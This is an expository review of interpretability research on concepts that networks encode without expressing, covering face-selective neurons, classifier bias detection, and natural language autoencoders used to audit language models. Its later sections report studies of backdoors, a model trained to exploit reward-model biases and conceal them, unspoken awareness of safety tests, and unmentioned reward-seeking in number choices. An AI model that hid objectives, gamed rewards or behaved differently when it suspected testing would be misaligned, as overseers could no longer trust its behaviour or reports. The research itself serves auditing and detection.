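A network can encode a concept that never appears in its output, for at least three reasons. The output may have no label for the concept, as when a classifier that sorts faces by age also encodes gender but can output only an age group. The network may not use the concept, as when a chatbot infers a user's occupation from context but the user's question has nothing to do with it. Or training may have stopped the network from expressing the concept, as when a chatbot acts on a hidden goal but never mentions it.

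The reason a concept doesn't show in the outputs determines whether researchers need to look inside the network. If an age classifier relies on gender, researchers can find out by showing it men and women of the same age. If a chatbot has a hidden goal, its answers should be skewed in ways a patient tester could notice. But if a network represents a concept without using it, only the activations can reveal the concept.

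### Concepts without a label

ImageNet photographs often include people, and researchers have tried to protect their privacy by blurring every face before training. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether classifiers trained this way still respond to faces. They captioned neurons in 12 classifiers trained on blurred photographs and the same neurons in classifiers trained on the originals, then inspected every neuron whose caption included "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". They counted 213 neurons selective for human faces in the ordinary classifiers and 142 in those trained on blurred photographs. Several of the 142 seemed to respond preferentially, though not exclusively, to women's faces or Asian faces. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the classifiers' output labels could not have shown this selectivity.

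However, these neurons may not have learned to detect human faces. The top-activating images all came from unblurred photographs, so the neurons were responding to sharp faces, which had rarely, if ever, appeared in training. A neuron could have learned to detect something else that a sharp human face also contains. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog with unblurred faces, and a dog's eyes and nose are arranged much like a person's. Other neurons might detect hair, skin or hats. A neuron that helps the classifier recognize kimonos, which have their own class, could have top images that show mostly Asian faces.

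Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing a neuron's activations on a person's face, the same face blurred, the back of the same head, and a dog's face. They could also caption the neurons of a classifier trained on photographs without any people. If it had nearly as many "face" neurons, the 142 would be weak evidence about what information remains after blurring. The main privacy concern is that a classifier could recognize individuals, and a neuron that responds to faces in general does not show that it can.

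DEXTER searches for prompts whose images activate a classifier. It starts from the class outputs, so it should find features the classifier uses. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One learned from equal numbers of men and women in each group, the other from data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER then wrote a report on each classifier's possible biases for each age group.

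People who knew about the biases in the data rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. The reports also closely resembled ones that the same system wrote from the training photographs, with an average similarity of 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Neither result is very informative, because raters who already know about a bias may be too easily convinced by a report that mentions it, and two reports by one language model about pictures of faces will be similar anyway. A more useful test would be to see whether readers who had not seen the data could tell from the reports which classifier was biased.

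Two other tests are more convincing. When Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent visual cue from each report and added it to the image prompt, the classifier's activation rose, so the language model had not simply invented the cues. They also used DEXTER's words to correct biased classifiers. One dataset, CelebA, contains few blond men, so a classifier can do well on average while misclassifying most of them. Another, Waterbirds, shows most waterbirds against water and most land birds against land. The researchers used CLIP to find the photographs that matched DEXTER's words, treated them as a separate group, and trained a new classifier with a method that concentrates on the group with the worst results. The table gives accuracy in percent:

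| How the classifier was trained | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| True group labels | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |
| Groups found with DEXTER | 91.3 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 92.0 |

DEXTER's groups worked about as well as the true groups. But two earlier methods, which look for patterns in the photographs that a classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, reached 89.2% to 92.4% accuracy on the worst groups. So someone with suitable photographs can find these biases from the classifier's outputs alone. DEXTER's advantage is that it can find the words without photographs, although correcting the classifier still requires them.

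### Traces of training in language models

Language models rarely lack words for a concept, but the worry is that they increasingly leave things out of their output. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore given priority to detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

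To test methods for finding such concepts, researchers usually train a behaviour into a model and check whether someone unaware of it can find it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied models after narrow finetuning, which is further training on a single subject. They gave random text to a model before and after finetuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference revealed the subject of the finetuning even on the first few tokens, though the text was unrelated to it. A model can therefore encode a concept where it has no apparent use for it.

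In the second of their November 2026 studies, Shone and Dunlap looked for such traces in individual neurons. They examined models with three kinds of trained behaviour:

- A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger.
- Emergent misalignment is broadly bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad example.
- Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, although those outputs seem unrelated to the trait.

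Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. To interpret the neurons, they used top-activating passages, automatic captions, and readings of what each neuron's output vector contributes to the model's output. These helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The output readings matter because a caption that describes a neuron's inputs can miss its effect on the output, as it did for the neuron that adds "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which would explain why a description of a neuron remains useful after further training.

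Outside these audits, the neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons may still be the better choice for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for and so has no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

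Auditors may get worse results than these with an ordinary commercial model. Comparing neurons before and after finetuning requires both versions of the model, and outside auditors may have neither. Minder and colleagues' result also suggests that narrow finetuning leaves unusually strong traces. A goal acquired gradually, from varied training data, might be harder to find.

### Natural language autoencoders

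A neuron's caption describes how a single number varies across many inputs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead caption the entire vector of activations at one token in one layer. Such a caption is about what the model is processing at that point in the text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study:

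1. The *activation verbalizer* receives a prompt in which the vector h takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
2. The *activation reconstructor* reads z but never receives h. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer from which h came, and it computes a vector ĥ from the text.

Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible by minimizing the average squared distance between them:

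L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and a description gets a higher reward if it leads to a reconstruction closer to h. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), one description leads to (0.8, 0.6), and another leads to (1, 0). The squared distances from h are 0.08 and 0.80, so training makes the first description more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average vector. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached fractions of 0.6 to 0.8.

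This objective does not require descriptions to be readable or true. To make them readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They then penalized the verbalizer for departing from this style. To check whether the two models were using a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, changed their order or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the words' ordinary meaning.

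The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more often correct when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

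Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they test in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, well before the model began to answer in Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

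In another case, the model was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. Steering changed the ending as intended about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house", so the description had identified something that influenced the rhyme. The steered model sometimes produced odd text.

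### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so in one run, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

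To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model grade the NLA description at each token. A response counted as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model was being tested. Describing a question as "GPQA-style", after a well-known science benchmark, counted, but saying that it had the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

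The comparison covered 16 evaluations and ordinary use. Among 50 internal coding conversations, the NLA measure flagged two (4%), both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never mentioned a test in its output. The model mentioned a test in more than 5% of responses only on the blackmail test. On that test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of explicit remarks, partly because 50 random tokens can easily miss a brief remark in a long response. Even tokens right next to such remarks had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

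The 5% threshold is uncertain. With only 50 coding conversations, the true rate of flagged responses in ordinary use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up, because a single description is enough to flag a response. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly indicating a test, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake. A rate just above the threshold on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence, though a rate far above it would be harder to explain by these errors.

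The researchers also tried to change how likely the model was to recognize a test. They steered it using the difference between its activations on a prompt saying that it was being tested and on a matched prompt that did not say so. Steering towards the first prompt raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they used, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. In one, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

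### Identifying a state and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the model's internal state. They imagine a description that lists words on which the state is active, such as "sorry", and adds a claim that the model is choosing a gentle way to break bad news. If the reconstructor can find the right vector from the words alone, the claim could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first explains how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

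A false statement about a state's role can change the reconstruction, but training penalizes it for moving the vector away from h, not for being false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false statements related to the passage did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right subject rather than truth. The experiment covered only statements about the input text, because nobody knows which statements about the model's "thinking" are true.

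This argument is correct about the reconstruction score, but it is less damaging to the study as a whole because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the score alone. They also use evidence from outside the NLA, namely the faulty training data and the change from "rabbit" to "mouse". Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such checks are hardest to find for the concepts that matter most, including hidden goals and awareness of being tested.

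They also argue that the experiments on test awareness do not establish what the state represents. A state that encodes the format of benchmarks, or how artificial a prompt looks, would also be more active in evaluations and less active when prompts are edited to look realistic. This is a serious objection to the comparison with ordinary use and to the rewritten prompts, because both change many things at once.

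The steering experiment partly addresses this. The steering vector came from a statement about testing and a matched control, so it should mostly represent the idea of a test rather than a benchmark's format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalysed nine safety evaluations in which researchers had steered the model away from that idea. In the three where the model had shown noticeable awareness of being tested before steering, steering reduced both the NLA measure and the model's own remarks about being tested. The NLA was therefore tracking something connected to what the model says about tests. But a model that no longer registers artificial formatting might also stop suspecting a test, so this result doesn't settle what the state represents.

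A further experiment could check whether the NLA measure tracks testing or only the format of the question. Researchers could give the model an exam-style question from a student checking homework, and a casually worded question with a note saying that it belongs to a safety test. The measure tracks testing if it is high for the casual question and low for the homework question, and format if the pattern is reversed.

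The verbalizer might also add an inference of its own. Because it is a version of Claude, it can recognize typical benchmark questions. If the activations encode only "difficult multiple-choice chemistry question", the verbalizer may describe an evaluation even if the original model made no such inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than it would be if the verbalizer could read the whole conversation, because it receives only one vector, but they acknowledge that it could in principle describe things the activation doesn't encode.

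Šekrst and Geld recommend that researchers test some of the statements about a state's role by altering the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. They also recommend reporting statements about a state's role separately from those that only identify the state, and requiring stronger checks when a mistake would have serious consequences. Finally, they want researchers to publish the rate of false statements about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for statements about the model's processing. This estimate is only a rough guide, since the verbalizer may not make fewer mistakes about text than about processing.

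### Auditors with and without access to activations

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. For instance, reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

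An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then audited the model. It could always question the model, and in some versions it could also use an NLA or an SAE, or search the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
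| Early training data, including the Oxford documents | No improvement, because searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | More agents found the root cause | No reliable improvement |

Access to all the data helped the agents less than access to the early part alone. They tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched there instead of looking for the Oxford documents.

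A typical successful agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. However, agents with an NLA did not find significantly more of the biased behaviours. Agents could notice the chocolate just by questioning the model, and the NLA mainly helped them explain it.

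The criterion for success also favoured access to activations. An agent that could only question the model would have had to elicit information that the model had been trained to conceal. The researchers had changed an earlier grading scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the model. That change is reasonable for a study of what information the model holds, but it means the results don't show that auditors need an NLA to discover that something is wrong.

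The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. The connection to reward models appeared only with an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and failing to find a concept in one layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't encode it.

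### Evidence for a hidden concept

Testing a claim that a model encodes something its outputs don't show requires a comparison with an auditor who sees only those outputs. This auditor should have the same time and computing power as the one with access to activations, and should be free to vary the inputs and ask follow-up questions. For test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a simple version in which the model is asked afterwards whether the conversation came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA because the question might prompt an inference the model hadn't made earlier, and because a deceptive model could lie. Both concerns are reasonable, but only a direct comparison would show how much the NLA adds.

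The claim needs a control network that lacks the concept, in addition to the networks with random weights used to test caption scores. For the face neurons, this could be the classifier trained on photographs without people. For the model with the hidden objective, it could be ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the Oxford documents. This control is especially important because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their verbalizer from the altered model, so the verbalizer itself may contain information about the Oxford study and could mention it even when the activations don't encode it.

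To check this, researchers could run the same verbalizer on activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5. If its descriptions still mentioned biased reward models, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer. That would still be evidence that the altered model had learned about the study, but not that it was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe. The experiment should be feasible, since NLAs seem to work well across different finetunes of one model. Running the whole audit on the ordinary model would also show how often agents report a hidden objective that doesn't exist.

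Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention, and the intervention needs its own control. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering them. A direction based on six questions from earlier Anthropic work on detecting backdoors worked no better than random directions. One based on the trigger itself worked better, but someone looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have the trigger.

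Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included a random control in an experiment on unspoken reasoning about rewards. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a small reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA descriptions at one token and steered the model with the resulting difference. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so the result is consistent with the model using information about the reward.

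Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. The steering would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief about rewards, a record of the prompt or a tendency towards certain answers. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In this case, a reader of the prompt and the answer could already have guessed that the reward mattered. A real hidden goal may leave no such clue, and an auditor would have to predict a new behaviour from the description and then test whether changing the activations changes that behaviour.
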